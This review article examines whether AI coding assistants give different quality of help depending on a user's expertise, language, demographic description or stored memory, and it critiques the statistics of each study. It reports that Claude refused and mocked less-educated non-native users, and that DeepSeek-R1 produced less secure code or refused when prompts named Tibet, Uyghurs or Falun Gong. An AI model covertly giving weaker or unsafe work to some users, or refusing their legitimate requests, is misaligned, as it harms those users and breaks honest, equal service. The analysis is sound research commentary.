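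In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students and five professional developers use ChatGPT for a multi-step web development task. Seventeen of the 26 eventually stopped using it. People with more coding experience were less likely to give up on it, although five professionals are too few to say much about professionals in general. Some failures began when users skimmed the instructions and left out details. In others, ChatGPT's answers didn't suit the user's level of expertise.

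While revising the paper, the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and GPT-5.1. The newer model was better at some tasks it could complete in one go, but the same kinds of failure appeared during longer work. The problems still exist, but this result doesn't show that they are as common as before or that they affect beginners just as much.

### Who gains more from an assistant?

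A beginner can get worse results than an expert and still gain more from the assistant. A beginner who could hardly have written a program alone may end up with one that mostly works, while the expert saves half an hour. To measure how much each group gains, researchers need results from both groups with and without the assistant. The experiments above only measured how people did with a model's help.

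Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which 33 young learners had access to Codex and 36 worked without it. The results suggested that access might help them learn. However, the learners were given expert-written descriptions of the tasks, and 32% of their prompts copied these exactly. This spared them much of the work that beginners find hardest, so a child who has to describe a program from scratch might benefit less.

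Completion rates can also hide differences in understanding. In a study by Prather and colleagues, which Zi and colleagues discuss, 20 of 21 beginners finished their assignment with AI help. If we counted only finished programs, we would see almost no gap between the students. But those who had struggled tended to overestimate their ability. They might find the next program just as difficult, or more so if they had to write it alone.

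*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people with different amounts of programming experience and found no significant differences in their accounts of vibe coding, including how much they enjoyed it and how often they ran into problems. These answers are self-reported, and a beginner who overlooks a bug may say that everything went smoothly. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, found that 78% of the relevant sources presented the practice as useful for beginners or non-programmers and 53% as a way for experts to work faster. Those percentages don't measure which group benefited more.

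Rani and colleagues cite an analysis of GitHub data by Song, Agarwal and Wen, which found that adopting GitHub Copilot increased a project's code contributions by about 6%. Contributors also spent more effort on coordination, especially the core members. This complicates comparisons between experts and beginners, because an assistant might help newer contributors submit more code while giving experienced ones more to review. A project-level total isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

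### When the same question gets a different answer

In the experiments with beginners, the model received the students' instructions but no description of the students. An expert who typed the same words would probably have got much the same code. Beginners were less skilled at writing the instructions the assistant needed. To test whether a model also treats beginners worse, a study has to change only the description of the person asking.

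*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models answer differently depending on the user's background, though not for programming. The researchers put a short biography before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education (high or low), English (native or non-native) and country of origin. For comparison, they also asked the questions without a biography. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small version of Llama 3, all now old.

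On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Results were less consistent on the science questions, where Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users but GPT-4's fell only slightly, possibly by chance. Across the two tests, accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education.

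Country mattered less for highly educated users. Claude did worse for those from Iran, but it did better for those from China than when it was given no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for this group across countries. Claude was also less accurate on TruthfulQA for highly educated women than for highly educated men, averaged across countries.

Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than anyone else. In some refusals, Claude said the question seemed too technical for someone with the user's background, even though it answered the same question for others. The researchers judged about 44% of the refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Refusals also counted as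 failures to give the correct answer, so they account for part of Claude's fall in accuracy.

The biographies probably exaggerated the effect. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that such descriptions can become caricatures. Few people describe their background before asking a science question, though a saved profile or a chatbot's memory could supply similar information, usually in a less extreme form.

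It is also uncertain how much of this applies to code. Claude was particularly likely to withhold answers about subjects such as drugs, weapons and anatomy, which seldom come up in programming. A more relevant possibility is that a model might treat a subject as too technical for the user and simplify the program or leave something out, which would be harder to notice than a refusal. Experiments that describe the user as a junior or senior developer and then test the code provide more direct evidence.

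### Does weaker English lead to weaker code?

Someone may know exactly what a program should do but have trouble explaining it in English. The coding experiments with students provide little evidence about such people. Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable difference between students who grew up speaking English and those who didn't, but all of them attended institutions that require fluent English. Thorgeirsson and colleagues accepted only people with advanced English.

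Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, looked at a much wider range of fluency, but studied writing tasks and excluded programming. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English, varying the quality of the content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (which includes spelling and punctuation). They then sent 5,000 of these requests to 34 models whose weights are free to download, and used another model to rate the answers.

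More fluent requests generally received better answers. Improving one aspect of fluency by one point out of four raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while using a model ten times as large raised it by about 0.21 points. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match the organisation and vocabulary of the request.

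Content had one of the strongest effects. In this study, low content scores meant vague or poorly developed ideas, so part of the apparent penalty for weak English may be a penalty for missing information. The researchers tried to preserve the meaning of each request and mostly succeeded, with people who checked a sample of translations rating them 4.13 out of 5 for this. Better grammar had only a small effect, and in comparisons between requests with similar meanings, it was associated with slightly worse answers. Including every requirement may therefore help someone with limited English more than correcting their grammar.

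There is some evidence that language errors can affect code as well. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which typos, rewordings and grammatical changes made several early coding models less accurate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Lucchetti and colleagues, who changed technical terms but not spelling or grammar. Neither result is much evidence about speakers of English dialects, who are fluent and may describe a program clearly.

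People can also write in their own language instead of English. Tokumasu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, on more than 1,100 programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Within each set of problems, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst languages was 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points for commercial models and 3.6 to 6.6 points for open ones.

Models tended to do best in the languages that each problem collection officially supported, so English was not always the best choice. This is possibly because they had seen the official versions of some problems during training. If so, the gap would be smaller on a user's original task. When the researchers translated problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, into English, the open models' median accuracy rose by 3.2 points but the commercial models' fell by 5.3. AtCoder's problems are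 often long and told as stories, which may make them harder to translate without losing a detail.

*Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) reports an even clearer exception, in which GPT, DeepSeek and Claude models all produced correct code more often from Chinese prompts than from English ones on a set of Python tasks. Changing the prompt's language sometimes led a model to solve a problem in a completely different way. For Java, no language was consistently better. These results make it hard to argue that people who write in Chinese generally get worse code, but they aren't evidence about languages with much less text online.

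The gap can be much larger when the assistant writes explanations. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), the same model wrote correct code comments 81% of the time in English but only 11% of the time in Chinese. The Chinese comments contained more language errors and more false statements about the code. A Chinese-speaking user could therefore get a working function with comments that describe it wrongly. An experienced programmer can check the comments against the code, but a beginner may rely on them to understand it.

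## Does telling the assistant who you are change whether the code works?

Describing the user can change the code an assistant writes, but there is little evidence that it often changes whether the code works. In the main experiment, Google's Gemini solved slightly fewer problems when the prompt described the user, while an open model from OpenAI appeared to solve more. Chance and missing answers could account for much of both results. A gap of about one percentage point between users described as junior and senior developers seems more reliable. Separate tests found that a Chinese model wrote less secure code when the prompt named groups that are politically sensitive in China, but a small replication attempt found no difference.

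### One problem, 19 prompts

Gupta and colleagues used 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of purely technical Python puzzles from programming contests. Hidden tests decide whether a solution works. They sent each problem to each model once with no information about the user and once with each of the 18 descriptions. Each description gave the developer's nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and experience (a junior with one year or a senior with seven).

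The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. Both came out in 2025 and are well behind the best current models.

The prompt described the background of the developer the model was assisting, without instructing it to write different code. Many earlier experiments had the model play a person instead, which makes their results harder to interpret, because a model that writes clumsy code while playing a beginner may simply be following instructions.

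The wording was still unusual. Before the main experiment, the researchers compared five ways of giving the same information, including a short profile and a first-person sentence beginning "For context: I am". They chose the "you are assisting" version because it made the user's identity show up most strongly in the output. This is a reasonable way to test whether an effect exists, but it probably makes the effect look more common than it would be with other wordings. The first-person version, which is closest to what people would type themselves, had a weaker effect.

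### How often the identity showed up

Both models produce reasoning before the final answer, and Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of the user's identity in both the reasoning and the answer. They counted culturally specific greetings such as "Hola" or "Namaste", mentions of nationality, gender or experience, and passages of at least four words in the user's presumed native language. The prompts were in English.

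| Sign of identity | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, answer | GPT-OSS, reasoning | GPT-OSS, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 19.2% | 65.4% | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Native-language text | 9.9% | 32.5% | 1.4% | 25.3% |
| Experience | 41.1% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| Gender | 12.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% | 0.9% |
| Nationality | 30.2% | 8.6% | 70.1% | 16.7% |

The user's gender came up in almost a third of GPT-OSS's reasoning but hardly ever in its answers. These mentions don't prove that gender affected the code, since a model may restate everything in the prompt before it starts on the problem.

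Gemini's answers contained about half as many of these signs for non-binary users as for women or men, and fewer for Indian users than for Brazilian or Spanish ones. The signs were also less common on harder problems. Four of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and refined Gemini's instructions until its labels almost always matched theirs. Gemini itself then did most of the counting.

A greeting in Spanish is harmless, and some users may like it. Code comments in Spanish are riskier, because a Spanish developer who writes a request in English may work in a team whose only shared language is English.

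### Testing the drop in Gemini's results

Gemini solved 713 of the 1,055 problems (67.58%) with no description of the user, and fewer with each of the 18 descriptions. The smallest drop was two problems, for a senior Spanish man, and the largest was 38, for a junior non-binary Indian developer.

To judge these drops, Gupta and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for comparing two sets of results on the same problems. This is how the two sets compare for the largest drop:

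| | Solved with the description | Failed with the description |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved without it** | 635 | 78 |
| **Failed without it** | 40 | 302 |

Most problems had the same outcome in both conditions, so they give no information about which one did better. McNemar's test looks only at the other 118. If the description made no difference, each of these would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like the toss of a coin, and we would expect about 59 on each side. The test measures how far the actual split of 78 to 40 is from an even one:

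(|78 − 40| − 1)² / (78 + 40) = 37² / 118 ≈ 11.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers. A value of 11.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0007, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.0028 for 18 comparisons, so the result is statistically significant. None of the other 17 drops met that threshold, although seven had p-values under 0.05 before correction.

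The paper also gives an odds ratio of 0.51 for this comparison, which is 40 divided by 78. This ratio covers only the 118 problems on which the outcomes differed, so it doesn't mean that the user was half as likely to get working code. Gemini solved 675 problems for this user, compared with 713 when it had no description.

A drop could also be real without reaching statistical significance. These comparisons typically have about 110 differing outcomes. With that many, the assistant would have to solve roughly 33 fewer problems when given a description, a drop of about three percentage points, for the difference to pass the corrected threshold. The experiment could easily miss an effect half that size.

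### Why 18 drops are not 18 confirmations

All 18 comparisons showed a drop, but they are not independent, because they all use the same neutral baseline, which the researchers ran only once. If Gemini happened to do unusually well on that run, every description would look harmful. So the chance of 18 independent coin tosses all landing on the same side, less than one in 100,000, doesn't apply here.

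When Gemini was told the user was a senior Spanish man, many individual outcomes changed, but the number of problems solved barely did. The published figures imply that 57 problems went from solved to failed and 55 went from failed to solved. In all, 112 outcomes changed, about 11% of the total, for a net loss of two problems.

Other coding tests have found about as many changes when the prompt stayed the same. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at 980 web development tasks. Between the two sets, 113 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. These tasks were very different from contest puzzles, so the close match with the Gemini result is partly a coincidence. Still, it shows that this many changes can occur when the user's stated identity stays the same.

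The total score can also change between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and settings. Agents work through many steps, so they may vary more than a model that answers once. Gupta and colleagues checked for variation between runs before deciding that one run was enough, but they used only 30 problems for each wording. Gemini's average drop would be half a problem out of 30, far too little to notice.

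On average, Gemini scored about 1.7 points lower with a description than without one. (The paper reports 1.54, but the 18 rows of its table average 1.66.) If the changed outcomes are mostly ordinary randomness, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a neutral run would land this far from the rest by chance roughly 2% of the time. If we instead estimate the randomness from the spread of the 18 scores, the figure is roughly 9%. The overall drop may well be real, but the evidence for it is about as strong as one borderline result.

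Even if the drop is real, the cause could be the extra text rather than the developer's identity. The neutral prompt had no background information, so adding a description also made the prompt longer and introduced details irrelevant to the puzzle. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which irrelevant persona details lowered a model's performance by up to 30%. A useful control would add a sentence of similar length about something trivial, such as the developer's favourite keyboard. If Gemini's score fell just as much with that sentence, the irrelevant text would explain the drop.

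### Comparing the users with each other

Comparisons between the 18 descriptions avoid both problems, because they don't depend on the neutral run and all the prompts contain the same kind of extra sentence. They also bear more directly on fairness, which depends on whether some users get worse code than others. The paper doesn't test these differences in correctness, but we can calculate the averages from its figures.

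| Description of the user | Gemini, problems solved | GPT-OSS, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 66.0% | 41.5% |
| Men | 66.1% | 40.9% |
| Non-binary | 65.7% | 41.3% |
| Brazilian | 65.6% | 40.7% |
| Indian | 65.8% | 41.2% |
| Spanish | 66.4% | 41.8% |
| Junior | 65.4% | 40.9% |
| Senior | 66.5% | 41.5% |

Gender made almost no difference to Gemini's results. The averages for women and men, each based on more than 6,000 programs, were 0.1 points apart. Given the randomness between runs, a true gap of more than about one point on these problems is unlikely. The experiments with real participants were much less precise and could have missed a gap of 10 points or more. On GPT-OSS, women scored slightly higher than men.

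The one significant drop also looks less like the effect of belonging to a particular group when we compare it with results for similar descriptions. Gemini solved 64.0% of problems for a junior non-binary Indian developer, but 66.9% for a junior Indian man, its second-best result with any description, and 66.1% for a junior non-binary Spanish developer. If describing the user as Indian, non-binary or junior strongly lowered Gemini's score, some of these other scores would have dropped too. The exact combination may have caused the drop, but we would need to repeat the runs to find out.

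The gap between juniors and seniors is more consistent. Gemini's solve rate was 1.1 percentage points lower for juniors, or about 11 of the 1,055 problems. It was lower for the junior in eight of the nine junior-senior pairs with the same nationality and gender, the exception being Indian men. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance would explain, gives a p-value of about 0.006. That p-value deserves some caution because the pattern was visible in the table before the test was chosen.

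One possible cause is that Gemini gives beginners simpler solutions. A program fails LiveCodeBench if it gives a wrong answer or takes more than six seconds. Suppose the task is to check whether a list of 100,000 numbers contains a duplicate. The most obvious method compares every number with every other, which takes about five billion comparisons and is too slow in Python. A faster method goes through the list once and keeps a record of the numbers it has seen. If Gemini used the simpler method more often for juniors, it would fail more contest problems, although the same code might be fine for a short list in a class exercise. The paper doesn't separate slow programs from wrong ones, so this is a guess.

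The results for nationality are harder to interpret. Both models did best for Spanish users and worst for Brazilian ones, but the gaps were only about a point, and on GPT-OSS the Brazilian descriptions also had more missing answers. Three countries are too few to support a general claim about the effect of nationality.

### Did GPT-OSS really do better?

GPT-OSS solved 387 problems (36.68%) without a description of the user and between 40.1% and 42.4% with one. All 18 gains were statistically significant after correction. Taken at face value, this would mean that telling the model almost anything about the user made it better at programming.

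Missing answers may be a less surprising explanation. GPT-OSS often used up its output limit while still reasoning and never produced a program. Gupta and colleagues retried with the limit raised from 16,384 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but 3,928 of the 20,045 answers were still missing. Three quarters of these were for hard problems. The neutral prompt had 275 missing answers, while the prompts with descriptions had 203 on average and never more than 228.

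How much this matters depends on whether the missing answers counted as failures. They almost certainly did, although the paper doesn't state this directly. Each published pass rate matches a whole number of problems out of the full 1,055, which includes those with no answer. The neutral rate of 36.68%, for example, is 387 out of 1,055, but no whole number out of the 780 returned answers gives that percentage.

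| GPT-OSS | Without a description | With a description (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 275 | 203 |
| Returned answers | 780 | 852 |
| Problems solved | 387 | 435 |
| Solved, as a share of all 1,055 | 36.7% | 41.2% |
| Solved, as a share of returned answers | 49.6% | 51.1% |

When we count only the returned answers, the gain shrinks from about 4.6 points to 1.4. This comparison is still rough because the neutral prompt had more missing answers, mostly on hard problems. The problems it did answer were therefore probably slightly easier, which would make the gain look smaller than it is. A fair comparison would use only the problems that both prompts answered, but the published tables don't allow that.

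The description of the user could have affected how many answers were missing. If GPT-OSS reasoned at greater length without a description, it would hit the limit more often and leave more users without a program. But the difference could also come from how the researchers handled retries. Neither explanation suggests that the model wrote better code when it was given a description of the user.

GPT-OSS's low scores are another reason for caution. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA reports 88.0% for the same model on LiveCodeBench problems from the second half of 2024. Gupta and colleagues used a wider range of problems and different settings, but those differences alone probably don't explain a gap of 50 points. Even among the answers they received, only about half passed. Something in the set-up may have lowered the model's scores, so its results are weak evidence of how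 it would treat users under normal conditions.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the effects of describing the user hold across both models. Their results support this for the signs of identity in the output, but not for correctness, which rose with one model and fell with the other.

### Is the code harder to maintain?

The largest differences in the study are in the maintainability index. Gemini's programs averaged 75.6 without a description of the user and scored lower with each of the 18 descriptions. The average was 72.5 for seniors and 68.2 for juniors. The lowest score, 65.8, was for a junior Spanish woman.

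The Cliff's delta for her programs was −0.52, a large effect. A randomly chosen program written without a description would score higher than one written for her about three times out of four. Differences by gender were smaller, with averages of 69.7 for women, 70.1 for men and 71.1 for non-binary users. GPT-OSS's scores were slightly higher with a description, but none of the differences was significant.

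The paper's abstract says that the effects on maintainability and style were all negligible (below 0.15). This is true of GPT-OSS and of both models' Pylint scores, but in the paper's own results for Gemini's maintainability, 16 of the 18 effects were larger than negligible. The discussion calls this drop the study's most robust finding.

A lower index doesn't necessarily mean worse code, because the index also depends on comments. Under Radon's formula, adding comments raises the index until they reach about 59%, after which more comments lower it. Radon's documentation lists comments both as a share of all lines and as a share of code lines. If the index uses the share of code lines, the percentage can go well over 100% in a program with comments explaining every step. Going from 59 to 140 comment lines per 100 lines of code would then lower the index by about 10 points, roughly the largest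 drop in the study, even if the code itself stayed the same.

Gupta and colleagues raise a related concern, that text in the user's native language might add lines and distort the score. The formula ignores language, so a Spanish comment has the same effect as an English one. Switching languages would therefore affect the score only if Gemini also wrote more text, or a different kind. The results partly fit this idea, since the drop was smaller for Indian and non-binary users, whose answers also contained fewer signs of identity. But GPT-OSS put native-language text in a quarter of its answers and its scores didn't fall, so such text doesn't always lower the index.

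The code itself may also have been longer. With several descriptions, Gemini's Pylint score rose while its maintainability index fell. Longer code can produce this combination, as in the two versions of the age-checking function. A junior might find a longer program with small, clearly named steps easier to follow, even if its index is lower. Removing the comments and scoring the programs again would show how much of the drop comes from the code, but the paper doesn't report this.

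### When the prompt names a political group

Gupta and colleagues also checked for security flaws with Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for known risky patterns. It flagged 40 issues in Gemini's roughly 20,000 programs and 916 in the 16,117 from GPT-OSS. Nearly all were of low severity, and there was no clear pattern by user. But contest puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or payments, so the models had few chances to introduce security flaws.

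CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested tasks where security matters more. The US security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. The prompt described the organisation the code was for, with phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of the description, including one with no added details, and the researchers sent each combination of task and description five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

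Without added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but that is a relative increase, equal to about eight more vulnerable programs per 100. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed.

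In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with sign-up and administration pages, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the pages containing users' data. The researchers repeated the request, and the site had severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much less serious flaws. The Uyghur site would have passed a simple test of whether its pages loaded, so pass rates alone can miss this kind of unequal treatment.

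The experiment was large, but its statistics are hard to assess. Each version of the description produced 250 programs, so the Tibet example amounts to 68 vulnerable programs against about 48. On its own, that difference has a p-value of roughly 0.03, which would not be significant after correction for 120 comparisons. The evidence would be stronger if CrowdStrike combined all the prompts that mentioned Tibet, but the published account gives no p-values or details of the tests. The vulnerability ratings also came from another language model. Its ratings matched a human reviewer's on 91% of a sample of 85 programs, but the word "Uyghur" in the code might affect them too.

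An informal attempt to repeat the result failed. *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, an online forum post, describes testing two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases and a neutral prompt on 20 tasks, five times each. Neither the original rating scale nor simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws showed a noticeable difference. According to the post, CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. With only 100 programs per phrase, the test had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, so the failure is only weak evidence against the original finding.

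If the effect is real, nobody has shown what causes it. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected unrelated tasks. *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, from The Decoder, mentions the simpler possibility that the model had seen less good code from regions such as Tibet. That could explain differences between places, but not the refusals.

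Not all of the differences are unfair. In CrowdStrike's first results, reported in September 2025, the share of flawed code from DeepSeek rose to 42.1% for projects linked to the Islamic State, and the model refused 61% of those requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Most people would want an assistant to refuse to help a terrorist group, but an open refusal is different from unsafe code that looks finished.

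A more recent test suggests that the problem may extend beyond DeepSeek and a few banned or disputed groups. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from China's Alibaba, wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. Like the Tibet figure, this seems to be a relative increase, so the practical difference depends on how often the model's code was already vulnerable.

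## Does the assistant build different software for different people?

It can, at least when the request leaves most of the design to the model. In a July 2026 experiment by Entezami and Endres, two models built different websites for users of different ages and genders who had asked for the same thing. The colours, page sections, sample text and organisation of the code all varied. The researchers didn't test whether the websites worked, so we can't tell whether any group got worse software.

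The contest problems give a model much less freedom, which may be why describing the user had little reliable effect on the correctness of its solutions. Eloundou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied users' names. They detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of responses to ordinary requests, but more often in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

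### The same request from 20 people

Entezami and Endres asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for a personal website and an online shop. They changed only the opening of each request. One version began, "Hi! My name is Emily, and I'm 24," while in another the user was Robert, aged 71.

There were 20 such identities, five each for young women, young men, older women and older men. The young people were 16 to 25 and the older ones 66 to 75. The researchers used the most common American names for each gender and decade of birth. Each model built ten versions of each website for every identity, for a total of 800. Every request went into a new chat with no stored memory.

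The personal website had to show the user's hobbies, skills and activities, using HTML for the content and CSS for the appearance. The request didn't include these details, so the models made them up. The shop also needed JavaScript for browsing and the shopping cart, and Python for accounts and payments.

The experiment had no unnamed user as a baseline, so if men's and women's sites differed, we can't tell which group's sites departed from what the model would have built without a name. It also used only five names per group, so an unusual response to one name could shift the whole group's average.

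Another limitation is that the experiment used only one kind of cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying the same identity in writing and advice tasks, and found that the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) likewise recommends treating such results as responses to a particular signal, such as a name or dialect, rather than to gender or race in general. So a user whose gender shows only in a profile picture or an old chat might get a different website from Emily's.

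### Colours, sections and invented skills

Nearly every personal site was a single scrolling page with a coloured header. The researchers examined 120 of them by hand, 30 for each group, and found clear differences within that layout. These are the numbers of sites with some of the features, adding the two models together:

| Feature | Young men | Older men | Young women | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
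| Dark blue | 23 | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Pink | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Web development as a skill | 23 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Woodworking as a skill | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Knitting or crochet as a skill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Basic computer skills, such as email | 0 | 26 | 0 | 22 |

One odd name can't explain the largest differences. Each name accounts for only six of these sites, so woodworking must have come up for all five older men.

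Among women, though, the use of blue varied with age. GPT-4.1 used dark blue for eight of 15 young women, close to the nine of 15 young men, but rarely for older women. In the online shops, blue was again more common for men and purple for young women, but green was spread more evenly than on the personal sites.

Contact sections appeared on 37 of the 60 sites for older people, 15 of the 30 for young men and six of the 30 for young women. The paper gives a p-value of 0.005 for the gap between young men and young women, but that figure seems to come from dividing both counts by 21, the number of young people's sites with a contact section, instead of by 30. With 30, the p-value is about 0.015. The gap of nine sites could also come from two of the names, so this result is weaker than the ones for woodworking and knitting. All ten photo galleries were on older people's sites, and DeepSeek made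 nine of them.

The skills GPT-4.1 invented followed familiar stereotypes most closely. It listed web design for eight young women and no young men, and it listed web development mostly for young men. But it listed programming almost as often for young women as for young men (six sites versus seven), and photography, one of the most common skills, did not differ significantly between the groups.

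Some associations were less predictable. GPT-4.1 put example products in about half of its shops. Clothing appeared in 19 of the shops for young men but in no more than four for any other group. Bath products were concentrated in the shops for older women.

### Fewer files, but not less code

The code differed by gender only in DeepSeek's online shops. These had an average of 5.45 files for men and 4.31 for women.

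| DeepSeek's shops, average | Men | Women | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 5.45 | 4.31 | 4.09 | 5.67 |
| Lines of HTML | 175 | 282 | 237 | 220 |
| Lines of CSS | 139 | 111 | 97 | 152 |
| Lines of JavaScript | 234 | 172 | 178 | 228 |
| Lines of Python | 142 | 158 | 138 | 161 |
| All four together | 690 | 723 | 651 | 761 |

Women's shops had fewer files but slightly more code. They had about 90 fewer lines of CSS and JavaScript combined than men's, and 106 more lines of HTML. DeepSeek may have put some of the styling and interactive code inside the HTML pages instead of in separate files, which would roughly explain these differences. Entezami and Endres suggest this for the styling. If it is also true of the JavaScript, the women's shops may have been just as interactive as the men's.

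The effects of age depended on the model and the task. DeepSeek wrote larger shops for older people, but GPT-4.1 wrote shorter personal sites for them, averaging about 137 lines against 165 for young people. Most of that difference was in the CSS, so the older people's sites may have looked plainer. DeepSeek's personal sites showed no difference by age, and the differences in GPT-4.1's shops were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models therefore wrote simpler code for older people in only one of these four cases.

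The choice of model mattered far more than the user's age or gender. The personal sites DeepSeek built were about three times as long as GPT-4.1's, regardless of who asked.

### What people noticed in their own websites

For the second part of the study, Entezami and Endres watched 20 people from a large public university build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. Everyone had used ChatGPT for at least a year, so it could draw on whatever it had stored about them. Half, chosen at random, first spent seven minutes sketching their ideas on paper. All 20 had an hour to build the site and did an interview afterwards.

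Thirteen participants said they had experienced personalisation. All of them described personalised content, and none mentioned personalised design or code. For eight, ChatGPT had filled in whole sections with what it knew about them. One woman had previously used it to edit her CV and didn't need to change the professional skills it added to her site.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT personalised the design and code without anyone noticing, because participants had nobody else's version to compare with their own and the researchers didn't send the same requests from other accounts. Three participants who never mentioned colours all got blue and white, which may be ChatGPT's usual choice. All the participants were between 19 and 36, so the study can't show whether older people get different websites in practice.

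It does show that much of the model's first version can remain in the finished site. Of the ten people who hadn't made a plan, seven kept the layout ChatGPT first gave them and mostly changed the text and pictures. Six of the ten who had sketched their ideas built sites with several pages. The groups are small, but it makes sense that people with no design in mind would accept the one they were given. If that design depends on a guess about the user, the finished site is likely to reflect that guess.

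### What ChatGPT remembers

One participant in the user study was unhappy to find that ChatGPT had saved his date of birth. The model would be able to determine his age from that as clearly as from the greeting in the experiment.

People often don't choose what ChatGPT saves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no request to save, such as "remember" or "note that". About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that about 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic.

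Since then, memory has become even more automatic. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, introduced in June 2026, that builds a picture of the user from past chats in the background. Users can read and correct a summary of this picture. ChatGPT may also list its sources below a response, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". If chat history is turned on, ChatGPT may also use the name on the account.

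Participants disagreed about whether this was welcome. "As long as they can personalize, I'm happy," said one. Several found that their stored memories were out of date or came from a single conversation that no longer mattered. Some wanted ChatGPT to remember their project but not personal details. One of them found it useful for ChatGPT to remember things about the code but said, "It doesn't need to remember personal information too."

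ChatGPT's project-only memory setting comes close to this. It lets chats refer to other chats in the same project but not to anything outside it. Users can also start an unpersonalised temporary chat, which ignores existing memories and custom instructions. But people have to know about these options, and only 12 of the 20 participants were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

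A model may also struggle to ignore irrelevant memories it is given. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, details stored from long conversations, then asked questions to which many of those details were irrelevant. The models' scores for appropriate answers were 26% to 61% lower than without memory. Filtering the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse. The test used general conversations and memory systems the researchers added themselves, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT brings personal details into code.

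### Personalisation or bias?

Adapting to users is easiest to justify when they have supplied a fact that matters to the task. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks which part to buy for an underwater camera. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but names a part that fits the user's equipment when it has memory. A programmer benefits similarly if the assistant remembers which database a project uses.

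Ignoring a user's identity can arguably be unfair too, because a "neutral" answer may suit some people better than others. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) examined which American universities and neighbourhoods chatbots recommended to people of different races. When the request gave no clue to the user's race, the recommendations resembled those for White users. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that reflected their background.

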